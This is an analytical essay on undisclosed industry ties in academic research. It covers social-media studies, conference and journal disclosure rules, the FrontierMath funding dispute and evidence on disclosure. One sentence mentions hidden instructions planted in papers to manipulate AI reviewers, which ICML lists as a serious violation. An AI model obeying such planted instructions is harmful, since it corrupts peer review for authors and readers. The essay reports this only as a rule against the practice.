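Papers with industry ties received more attention from other academics, policymakers, the news and social media users. The ties may not be the cause, because companies may seek out scientists who are already prominent. But the attention makes disclosure more important, since policymakers may rely on a paper without knowing about its authors' ties. *Google Academics Inc* (2017), a report on Google-funded papers from the campaign group Tech Transparency Project, gives an example. When Eric Schmidt ran Google, he told Congress in writing that the company was not a monopoly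 and cited a paper in support, without mentioning that Google had paid for it.

### Which topics had the most ties

The researchers sorted the papers into five topics by bibliographic coupling, a method that groups papers citing the same earlier work. Ties were common in research on how people share misinformation and rarer in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms the platforms cause.

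There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, but they averaged about half as many academic citations each, so the two topics had similar citation totals. Misinformation research received considerably more public attention overall, partly because there was more of it. Its lower citation rate is a little surprising, because papers with industry ties were cited more often in the study as a whole. Tied papers therefore can't have been cited more simply because they were concentrated in misinformation research.

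Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued that technology companies benefit from research that attributes problems to users instead of products. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or supported studies of "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. Such studies can be honest and useful, but they do not test whether the platform's design spreads the stories.

The difference between topics is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Companies may have changed what researchers study, or they may have funded people who were already interested in users' behaviour. Access to data may also matter. According to the essay, platforms gave outsiders some data about what users posted but almost no way to examine the platforms' algorithms. That would push all researchers towards studying users, though it would not by itself explain why those with industry ties did so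 more than others.

In October 2026, a lawsuit over harm to minors led to the release of internal Meta documents. By O'Connor's account, they describe a plan to work with the National Academies of Sciences on youth mental health and "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, Meta would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla could not point to comparable documents from technology companies. The new documents show that Meta wanted to steer research away from its product features, but they do not show that it changed the work of any author in the study. O'Connor is active in this debate, and her summary covers only selected parts of the documents.

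### Editors and reviewers

The researchers also found industry ties for 34% of 80 academic editors who had handled the papers and about 30% of 82 reviewers whose names were public. They estimated that about 80% of papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with such a tie.

A simple calculation gives a slightly higher figure, with about 83% of papers having at least one tie. If each paper had one editor and two reviewers, and ties were independent of one another, the share without any tie would be 0.51 × 0.66 × 0.70², or about 17%.

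The 83% depends on these assumptions. It would be 76% with one reviewer per paper and 88% with three. It would be lower if tied editors and reviewers tended to handle papers by tied authors, because more of the ties would fall on the same papers. This is likely, since editors look for reviewers who know the topic and some topics have far more ties than others. Any of these differences, or rounding to "one in five", could explain the gap between 83% and the published estimate.

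Even if no author had a tie, 68% of papers would still have at least one tied editor or reviewer at the estimated rates. The 80% estimate therefore reflects how many people handle a paper more than how independent its authors are. A tied reviewer is also less concerning than a tied author, because the reviewer only advises on the paper and may have opposed it.

The rates for editors and reviewers are uncertain too. If the 80 editors were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for their 34% rate would be about 24% to 45%. The interval for reviewers would be about 21% to 41%. The percentage of editors with ties may also differ from the percentage of papers handled by an editor with ties, because some editors handle many more papers than others.

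Other research suggests that journals do not manage editors' conflicts well. *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan, 2023) examined half a million papers from six publishers that name the editor of each paper. At PNAS, 10.5% of papers had an editor who had recently collaborated with an author, although its ban on this was the strictest of the six. Introducing the ban in 2011 and extending it from 24 to 48 months in 2014 had little effect. Papers with such a connection also tended to be accepted faster, though Liu and colleagues caution that favouritism may not be the cause.

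The 10.5% figure covers personal connections, not company ties, so it can't be compared with the 34%. But a journal that often fails to enforce an explicit ban on editors handling their collaborators' papers is unlikely to be better at noticing an editor's old grant from Google. Readers could not check for such ties either when Liu and colleagues reviewed journals' policies, because journals did not publish editors' disclosures with the papers.

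At least one journal has since disclosed an editor's ties. In September 2026, *PNAS Nexus* published *Correction to: Information from social ties predicts conspiracy beliefs* (2026), which added that the editor of a 2025 paper had received research funding from Google and Meta and had written papers with one of the paper's authors. The notice gives no reason for the correction, which may be unrelated to the study.

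### How much funding public data miss

In the study's check of editors' CVs, described earlier, public data showed only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded an editor. For example, if a CV listed Meta funding for 2018, 2019 and 2020 but public data showed it only for 2019, one of the three years would count as visible.

A person counts as tied if any funded year within the look-back period is visible, so a 14% chance of seeing each year does not mean that the true number of ties is about seven times the number found. For someone funded in three consecutive years, the chance that at least one year is visible is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%, if the years are independent. The plausible range for the yearly chance, 5% to 25%, gives 14% to 58%. The chance would be lower if visible years tended to belong to the same people, and higher for a paper with several company-funded authors.

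The 14% also applies only to funding. A joint paper with company staff is public by definition, and past employment often appears in the affiliations on earlier papers. The search therefore probably found most collaborations but missed many grants. More than 49% of papers probably had a tie, but the check can't show how many more.

These findings matter more for counts based on acknowledgements. Gnewuch and Ruas found that about 10% of papers at leading AI conferences named a company as funder. A paper that names no company funder is weak evidence that its authors have no company funding. Multiplying the 10% figure by seven would still be wrong, because it measures funding for a paper, while a CV shows who has funded a person.

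In their essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a rough comparison between the number of people Meta had funded and the number of papers acknowledging its funding. Meta's research blog listed more than 1,000 people who had received its awards or fellowships through open competitions. OpenAlex, an open publication database, listed only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged funding from the company. Since most researchers write several papers, the comparison suggests that much of the funding is hard to see. It can't show how often researchers fail to disclose it, because some fellows may have left research or joined a company, and publication databases miss many funders that papers do name.

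The editors whose CVs the team could use may also differ from other researchers. People who list every company grant on a public CV are probably more open about funding than most, so 14% could overstate how much is visible for everyone else. But editors tend to be senior and to have held more grants, many of which would have supported work other than the papers in the public data, so 14% could also be too low.

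### Whether the ties should have been disclosed

The researchers' most debatable choice was to treat past co-authorship with company staff as a tie that should be disclosed. Springer's policy lists grants, employment, shares and consulting fees as examples of interests to report, but does not mention earlier joint papers. An author who read it carefully could reasonably leave a 2020 paper with a Meta scientist out of a 2022 disclosure statement.

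The policy only partly supports that author's view, since its examples also include "professional interests" and "personal relationships", and the list is explicitly incomplete. Springer also tells editors to withdraw from a paper if they have previously published with one of its authors. If co-authorship can compromise an editor's judgement of a colleague, it might also affect a researcher's judgement of a colleague's employer. PNAS's wording is broad enough to support either reading.

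A better argument for counting collaboration in this field is that researchers depend on the companies for data. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that social media companies control the data about their platforms, whereas scientists who study other industries can often produce their own. A researcher who wants access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a large project on the 2020 US election in which Meta approved the experimental designs and academics could join only if they had taken part in an earlier Meta data project. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

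It therefore seems right to tell readers about such collaborations, but harsh to accuse authors of breaking a rule that didn't mention collaboration. Separate results for funding, employment and co-authorship would let readers apply their own definition. Counting only funding and employment would probably give a share below 49%, before allowing for grants the search missed.

Some ties may also have had little to do with the paper. In medical studies that checked, a median of 45% of undisclosed payments were related to the work. Springer asks for interests "directly or indirectly related" to the work. A researcher's past Google grant for machine translation is at least indirectly related to her new paper about political arguments on Twitter, because Google owns YouTube and has an interest in how governments regulate social media. She may see no connection, but authors may not be the best judges,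 since they tend to regard their own ties as harmless.

The result would not disappear even if many of the invisible ties were irrelevant. If half of the 86 papers with invisible ties had only irrelevant ones, 102 papers (35%) would still have a disclosable tie, and in 43 of them it would be invisible.

The figure for reviewers is the least reliable, because the 82 whose names are known may differ from the rest. PNAS normally keeps reviewers' names confidential, but under its 2020 rules it published them for papers contributed by members of the Academy, who chose the reviewers themselves. The members may have picked well-known scientists, who are more likely to have company ties, though the rules excluded anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the past 48 months. If the true rate for reviewers were 15% instead of 30%, the simple calculation would put the share of papers with a tie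 somewhere at 76%, down from 83%. The results for authors would not change.

### Replies to the study

O'Connor reports that the essay and the study led to "big feelings", often among academics who receive money from technology companies or collaborate with them. Some asked the team to tone down its work or called it polemical. Others said their friends at Meta were good researchers, or that technology products do not cause harm the way tobacco and oil do.

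These objections concern the team's tone and the comparison with tobacco, and don't show that any ties were wrongly identified. The point about good researchers is also compatible with the results, because the team does not accuse authors of misconduct and says that companies may simply support scientists whose interests already suit them. However, O'Connor chose which objections to repeat, and her opponents might put their case better.

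Two researchers who took part in the election project had already defended it against other critics. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agreed that companies have too much power over data but strongly rejected the claim that the project had given Meta control over how variables were coded. The critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifications makes results hard to replicate. They added that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm to reduce polarization while the data were being collected, and that the original papers did not explicitly mention this. The exchange shows why a reader might want to know about a collaboration even when it involved no payment, though it does not test the study's counts.

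Authors can disclose such ties in detail. NBER, an American economics research organisation, hosts a statement that lists each author's ties to Meta and related companies, including direct research funding and attendance at events where Meta paid for food, travel or lodging. González-Bailón and Lazer are among the authors listed.

In their statement, the study's authors also disclose travel costs paid by Google and Meta, a paid talk at Amazon, and a role in a $50,000 Meta grant. Two of them belong to a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

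### How to run the same study on NLP papers

An NLP version of the social media study would need a random sample of papers from the main conferences. About a third of NLP papers have a company author, whose tie is already visible in the affiliation line, so a sample of papers with only university authors would be most useful. With 300 such papers, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The average ACL paper had 4.9 authors in 2024, so the investigators would have to look up as many as 1,500 people, somewhat more than in the social media study.

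Researchers would also have to define a disclosable tie. For conferences that don't ask about competing interests, they could apply an outside standard, such as Springer's three-year window, but they should then describe the result as the share of ties that a journal would have asked about.

A list of four companies would be too short for NLP, where authors have ties to Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and many others. Adding companies can only raise the share of papers with a tie, so the investigators should choose the list in advance and publish separate results for the largest firms.

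Counting past co-authorship as a tie would be an even bigger problem in NLP than in social media research. About 28% of papers at the main NLP conferences up to 2022 had a company author. If each of an academic's papers had that chance of including a company author, someone with five papers in three years would have an 81% chance of a tie through co-authorship alone, and someone with ten would have a 96% chance. The true figures would be lower, because the same people tend to work together repeatedly, but nearly every paper with several active authors could still have a tie. Co-authorship would need its own category, perhaps limited to continuing projects or to work that depended on a company's private data.

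For each remaining tie, two people could independently judge whether the company had a stake in the paper's result. An OpenAI grant clearly matters for a paper that compares GPT models with their competitors, but much less for one on medieval Icelandic grammar. Reporting both the total number of ties and the number judged relevant would answer one of the main objections to the social media study.

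A language model could collect the ties that papers disclose. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* tested one such program, InfluenceMapper, on research into whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. When the program identified a company as a study's funder, it was right 98% to 100% of the time. This figure does not measure how many funders it missed, and no program can extract undisclosed ties from a paper.

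To find the undisclosed ties, the investigators would need earlier papers, company award lists and the public employment histories that some authors have on OpenReview. Students write many NLP papers, and their internships may appear only on a CV or personal web page. Matching people by name would also cause errors, especially where many researchers share a name, so someone would have to confirm each match by hand.

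A thorough CV search for a random subset of authors would show how much the public data had missed, as the check on editors did. It should cover internships and jobs as well as funding. Two people should check each author, since the searchers in the ACL 2022 study agreed on internships in only 71% of cases. The investigators should also report how many authors had too little information online, and how the results would change if all or none of them had ties.

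They could not repeat the part about reviewers, because NLP conferences usually publish their reviewers' names in a single list without saying who reviewed which paper. The list would be enough to estimate how many reviewers have company ties, without relying on the few whom authors had chosen or who had agreed to be named. But a paper with three reviewers and a senior reviewer would probably have at least one reviewer with a tie even if ties were fairly rare. If each of the four had a 30% chance of having a tie, 76% of papers would have at least one, not counting the authors' own ties.

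## What conferences and journals ask authors to disclose

Two of the largest machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, now require authors to tell readers who funded their work and what conflicts of interest they have. The ACL conferences, which have published most NLP research, have no such requirement. All these conferences also have conflict-of-interest rules for choosing reviewers, which are easy to mistake for rules about disclosure to readers.

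### How NeurIPS introduced its rule

Before 2020, machine-learning conferences asked authors for little or no disclosure, which is the main reason only three of 10,772 papers from 2015 to 2019 had a conflict-of-interest statement. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose funding and competing interests. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* described it as one of the first and largest AI conferences to do so. That year, NeurIPS also began requiring authors to discuss how their research might affect society. It no longer requires a separate section on those effects, but it still requires the financial disclosure.

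The 2020 version of NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors to list any outside funding or support for the submitted work during the previous 36 months, including hardware, cloud computing and help with programming. They must also list financial relationships from the same period with any organisation broadly relevant to the paper, even if the money did not support the work. There is no minimum amount, so a small lecture fee counts.

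The questions closely resemble those on the medical journals' 2009 form, except that NeurIPS doesn't ask about family members' finances or non-financial ties.

The wording of NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* has changed little since 2020. The current version doesn't require authors to repeat an employer they already list as their primary affiliation. Its examples of support now include data processing and labelling, which companies sometimes pay for when researchers build a new dataset. The 2020 text also told authors to disclose "interactions" with relevant organisations, which could be read to include unpaid collaborations. The current text refers to "financial relationships" instead, which excludes them.

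### What the venues require now

ICML's 2025 rules, *Publication Ethics*, required authors to report any substantial conflict of interest to the program chairs, the researchers who run paper selection. If the conference accepted the paper, authors also had to describe the conflict in the final version and name all sources of financial support. The 2026 rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, keep both steps and give an example of what to report: industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product.

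| Venue | What authors must report | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Funding for the work, and relevant financial relationships in the 36 months before submission | Readers of the final version |
| ICML | Financial and other substantial conflicts, and sources of financial support; no fixed period | Program chairs and an integrity chair during review; readers of the final version |
| ICLR | Nothing compulsory; an optional ethics statement can cover conflicts of interest and sponsorship | Reviewers and readers |
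| ACL venues | Nothing compulsory | Readers, if authors mention a tie in the acknowledgements |
| *Language Resources and Evaluation* (an NLP journal published by Springer) | Financial and non-financial interests from the three years before the work began | Editors and readers |
| *Science* and *Nature* | Financial and non-financial conflicts | Editors at submission; readers after publication |

The ACL entry relies on Bosten and Kleinberg, who found that the association's code of ethics does not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. They point out that NLP researchers already declare their conflicts when they publish in journals, so the same person may disclose competing interests in a journal article but not in a conference paper.

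ACM, the main professional society for computing, and AAAI, which runs one of the large AI conferences, have ethics codes that tell members to be open about circumstances that could create a conflict of interest, but the codes don't require a statement in each paper. Individual ACM conferences can go much further. FAccT, which publishes research on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, has one of the broadest rules in the field. In 2022, FAccT's *Funding sources disclosure* asked for grants, contracts, jobs, royalties, patent applications, and fees for consulting, speaking or expert testimony from the previous 36 months, and told authors to list any tie they were unsure about. If company employees had shaped a paper without being listed as authors, the authors had to list the company as having played a role, even if it already appeared among their affiliations.

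The conference with the strictest rule often publishes papers that criticise technology companies. Readers may care most about the independence of authors who write such papers, as Abdalla and Abdalla argued about AI ethics.

### The same ties under two sets of rules

Suppose a university team began a comparison of language models in January 2025 and submitted it in May 2026. The next table applies the NeurIPS and Springer rules to five of the team's ties.

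| Tie | NeurIPS | Springer journal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave free model credits for the experiments | Yes | Yes |
| One author was an intern at Google in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Another author had a Google grant that ended in June 2022 | No | Yes |
| The third author's husband works for Anthropic | No | Yes |
| The team wrote an unrelated paper with Meta staff in 2025, without payment | No | Unclear |

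The Google grant falls outside the NeurIPS period because NeurIPS counts back three years from the submission date, to May 2023, whereas Springer counts back three years from the start of the work, to January 2022. For a long project, the two periods can therefore begin more than a year apart. The NeurIPS period is easier for outsiders to check because the submission date is public.

For most of these ties, ICML would require disclosure only if a reasonable person could think they had influenced the paper. This lets authors omit irrelevant ties, but it also lets them decide what is relevant, and medical authors often left out payments related to their work.

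### Penalties

At NeurIPS, omitting the funding statement seems less risky than making a mistake in the paperwork used for review. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist about methods and research ethics. According to the NeurIPS handbook, an author whose OpenReview profile is out of date also risks rejection, because the conference uses these profiles to keep papers away from reviewers with a conflict of interest. The handbook says that final papers "must include" a funding statement but mentions no penalty for leaving it out. Authors may not notice this requirement when they submit, because NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) links to the handbook but doesn't mention the statement.

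ICML's written rules allow stronger penalties. Breaking its ethics rules can lead to sanctions or rejection, and the conference keeps a list of violators that it may share with other conferences and journals. Its examples of serious violations include collusion between authors and reviewers and hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI reviewers, but not undisclosed funding.

Journals can correct or retract a published paper, but they seldom retract one over a conflict of interest alone. By April 2020, the Retraction Watch database, which covers all of science, listed conflict of interest as a reason for 165 retractions and as the only reason for 19 of those.

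### Conflicts between authors and reviewers

The rules for assigning reviewers are meant to stop people from judging the work of friends, relatives and close colleagues. At NeurIPS, people cannot review a paper by a family member, their doctoral student or supervisor, or anyone who has shared an employer or written a research article with them in the past three years. ICML (2026) based its definitions on those NeurIPS used in 2024.

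These rules concern relationships between people, so they can miss a company's interest in a paper. For example, if a professor with a Google grant submitted a study that ranks Google's latest model first, NeurIPS could assign a Google employee to review it, because a grant does not make the professor a Google affiliate. NeurIPS could also assign an employee of OpenAI, whose model came second.

NeurIPS (2020) had a slightly broader rule, which counted any recent collaboration between two people as a conflict, including grants and internships. The current rule names only co-authorship, which is easier to check automatically from publication records. But an intern who worked with a Microsoft researcher on a project that led to no paper would now be covered only through the shared employer.

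Readers learn little from these declarations because they have to look up each author's profile separately, and because authors can hide some personal relationships from everyone except the program chairs.

### How anonymous review gets in the way

A funding statement can reveal to reviewers who wrote a paper, for example by naming a fellowship and a particular university's computing centre. The NeurIPS (2026) template therefore hides the statement until authors prepare the final version, and ICML (2026) tells authors to leave out even grant numbers.

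As a result, NeurIPS reviewers may praise an evaluation of a company's safety filter without knowing that the company funded it. By the time the funding statement appears, the conference has accepted the paper, and reviewers can no longer ask for an extra comparison or a more cautious conclusion.

ICML's two-step system is a partial solution. The program chairs see the conflicts during review and can share limited details with others if they think a fair assessment requires it. For example, they could disclose that the maker of the tested product funded the study without naming the university. But a few chairs can't look closely at thousands of submissions, so they would need software, or a simple question on the submission form, to pick out papers that evaluate a funder's product.

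It is also unclear how much reviewers would use the information. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues described a randomised trial at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Reviewers who received the authors' disclosures gave papers nearly the same scores as reviewers who did not. They may have judged correctly that the ties hadn't harmed those papers, or they may not have known how to adjust for them. Either way, the trial suggests that hiding funding from reviewers may do less harm than one would expect.

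### FrontierMath and the late disclosure of OpenAI's funding

A dispute over a mathematics test shows the risk of letting a funder control the timing of disclosure. In November 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a test made up of hundreds of very difficult unpublished problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the best AI models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The paper describing the test did not mention OpenAI.

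On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI posted a new version of the paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for supporting the test's creation.

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, then reported that six important contributors had told her they hadn't known that OpenAI would have privileged access to the problems. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Critics also worried about the score, because a company that can see a test's answers could train its model on them.

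Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch AI, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. Epoch had told some contributors, but not systematically, that an AI company was providing funding, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

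Later that month, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The December result came from an earlier version of o3, OpenAI had probably let it use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the April result does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

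The critics were right that the mathematicians should have known about the funding before they agreed to contribute, and Epoch AI accepted this. But nobody has shown that the funding affected the problems or that OpenAI broke its promise. The harm was to trust in the result, which depended on a private agreement that outsiders could not check.

The paper appeared on arXiv, which doesn't require a funding statement. If Epoch AI had published it at NeurIPS, it would have had to name OpenAI as a funder in the final version, because the NeurIPS rule covers support for data collection. That could have given Epoch AI a reason to refuse the secrecy clause. But NeurIPS doesn't ask whether a funder owns the data or can see the answers. For a test of AI models, this matters more to readers than the money. A conference could add that question for papers that introduce such tests.

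### Proposals for computing

Bosten and Kleinberg propose the smallest change, a statement or checkbox about conflicts of interest when authors submit to ACL venues. They also want authors to describe each conflict. This description is essential because a ticked box alone wouldn't distinguish a Google employee from someone who once received a free graphics card. The form would also work with anonymous review if reviewers couldn't see the answers, as ICML's rule shows.

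They expect such a statement to greatly reduce the harm from industry ties. This is probably too optimistic, because many papers already list a company affiliation and the statement would add little to them. It would add most to papers whose authors list only universities.

Other proposals would record disclosures outside individual papers. Abdalla and colleagues recommended a central database of researchers' financial ties to companies. J.P. Loo, commenting on a 2026 open letter by philosophers, suggested a personal register of interests that each paper could refer to. An author would then enter a grant once instead of remembering to disclose it in every paper, and readers could see how the author's ties had changed since publication.

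Computer science already has part of such a register in OpenReview's public employment histories, which authors have a reason to keep current because their papers may be rejected if they don't. Adding fields for grants, gifts and fellowships would be much easier than building a new database. Neither proposal would require technology companies to report their payments, as American drug companies must, so the entries would still depend on what researchers chose to report.

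A 2025 essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues makes the most demanding proposals. They want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors about their ties several times during publication, and to audit past papers for undisclosed ties. Authors who fail to disclose a conflict could face mandatory retraction, and reviewers who do so could be barred from reviewing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suggest a database of conflicts, shared by many journals, to protect people who make honest mistakes.

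Bak-Coleman and colleagues also want editors to ask who saw the data first when a company helped produce a paper. Company scientists sometimes see the results before anyone else and can quietly abandon a project that turns out badly. The essay also proposes that journals publish company experiments on people only if an independent ethics board approved them, and that technology journalists routinely ask scientists about company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to end collaboration with industry, which they value as a source of data and a way to get research used.

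Repeated questions and a shared database seem sensible, because many authors don't realise that a tie is relevant. Mandatory retraction is harder to defend. Journals normally retract a paper when readers shouldn't rely on its findings, but an undisclosed grant doesn't make a result false. Retraction would be especially harsh where the policy was vague, as Springer's is about past co-authorship. A prominent correction would inform readers just as well, and journals could save retraction for authors who hid a tie deliberately.

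### The philosophers' open letter

In July 2026 Cailin O'Connor, who co-wrote that essay, and Craig Callender published the open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure. According to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026), O'Connor told *Science* that connections between philosophy and industry had grown greatly in the past five years. Philosophy has historically attracted little private research money, and O'Connor and Callender think this is why it has almost no norms for disclosing such funding.

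Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) reprints the letter's central proposal, that authors report any potential conflict that could "reasonably appear to relate to their research". Financial conflicts include jobs, consulting, grants and investments. Non-financial ones include past affiliations, unpaid consulting or writing, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. The proposal is considerably broader than the NeurIPS rule, which leaves out unpaid work and personal relationships. According to the letter, *Science* and *Nature* already require a similar range of disclosures.

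At least one philosophy journal, *Philosophy of Science*, already required every author to submit a declaration of competing interests under its *Publishing ethics*. After the letter appeared, a representative of *The Journal of Philosophy* wrote that its editors would consider the proposal before reopening submissions.

Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, worried about the burden of disclosure. He doubted that he could work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over 20 years, and he knew of no academic discipline that treats ordinary travel support as a conflict. Medicine does, however, and NeurIPS lists travel support as an example of what to disclose. Both limit how far back authors must go, which removes most of the difficulty of tracing old trips. O'Connor replied that professors in California, where both teach, already have to report privately funded travel, but Lin disputed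 this. Since two professors under the same state's rules disagreed about them, a journal can't assume that authors will know what to report.

Lin also asked where disclosure should stop. *Science*'s policy covers personal beliefs that might interfere with an unbiased process, and by the same logic a journal could ask about religion or voting. O'Connor answered that industry influence is different because companies often enter academia to protect a dangerous product. Lin thought one could say the same of some churches and political parties. A more practical distinction is that readers can often infer an author's politics from the paper, but not a consulting contract.

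Another commenter asked what to do about researchers who have signed non-disclosure agreements, but no one answered. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI is an example of this problem. A journal could refuse to publish a paper whose authors are not free to name a funder. Researchers would then at least know the consequence of such an agreement before signing it.

Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but asked whether it would lead to bans on industry-funded papers. Callender replied that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases such as tobacco. He also mentioned options in between, such as the University of California's policy that accepting tobacco money triggers a special review.

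In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar accepts disclosure of industry funding but argues that the letter goes too far in asking about personal relationships and calling for disclosures on already published papers. He also argues that philosophers have stronger incentives to criticise AI than to praise it, because critical papers are easier to publish and language models have made teaching harder. In his view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the literature less one-sided. He asks why the letter's supporters would stop at disclosure if AI companies really resemble tobacco companies.

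Callender replied that a small minority of funded work can still do great damage. Most research that linked smoking to cancer had public or non-profit funding, and a handful of scientists had an outsized influence on climate change denial.

Academic incentives are a weak argument against the policy, even if Kumar is right about them. Everyone in the field knows that critical papers are popular and can allow for that, but readers can't allow for a grant they don't know about. His concern about further measures is fairer, since the letter ends by inviting journals to consider going beyond required disclosure. Kumar disclosed at the end of his essay that a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation had funded it.

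### Whether disclosure works

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, is the best-known evidence against relying on disclosure. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. In one group whose advisers earned more for high estimates, the estimators knew about this conflict of interest.

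Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators discounted the biased advice, but not by enough. Their estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18, respectively. Disclosure therefore moved estimates further from the first group's, and the advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about bias once that person has been warned. Both could apply to a researcher who knows that the paper will include a competing-interests statement.

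However, writing a paper differs from guessing the value of a jar of coins. An adviser in the experiment could add $4 without consequence, whereas a researcher who exaggerates has to get past reviewers, and other people may rerun the study. Researchers also have long-term reputations to protect, while the advisers were anonymous. The coin-jar experiment is a good reason to doubt that readers will correct for a conflict by the right amount, but weaker evidence that disclosure makes papers more biased.

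Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. A professor could similarly turn down a small consulting fee to avoid having to mention it in every paper for the next three years. This effect would be weaker for students and junior researchers, who may need an internship or a company grant too much to refuse.

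Disclosure would let researchers count industry ties across a field, even if it didn't change any reader's mind about a paper. Estimates of company funding are uncertain mostly because researchers have to search CVs and award lists for ties that authors could have reported in a sentence.

### Checklists and automatic checks

Most of the evidence that checklists change what authors report is about research methods rather than financial interests. In 2020, NLP conferences began asking authors to complete a checklist about the details others would need to repeat an experiment. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses and found that papers reported more of these details after the checklist began. Other changes in the field may have contributed, since this was a comparison over time. The finding is consistent with the rise in declarations at the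 *BMJ* after the journal began asking specific questions.

Authors have more reason to comply with a methods checklist, though, than with a request to disclose industry ties. Reporting settings makes a paper look more careful, and reviewers can see if something is missing, but neither is true of an old consulting job. A list of specific questions would probably help authors who forget a tie or don't think it counts, but not those who prefer to keep it private.

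OpenReview could require every author to complete the disclosure form before accepting a final paper, and a program could compare the answers with the employment histories already on the site. If an author's profile listed a part-time job at Amazon that the form omitted, the program could flag the difference for the author to explain before publication. This check would not catch gifts, shares or free model credits, because the profiles don't record them.
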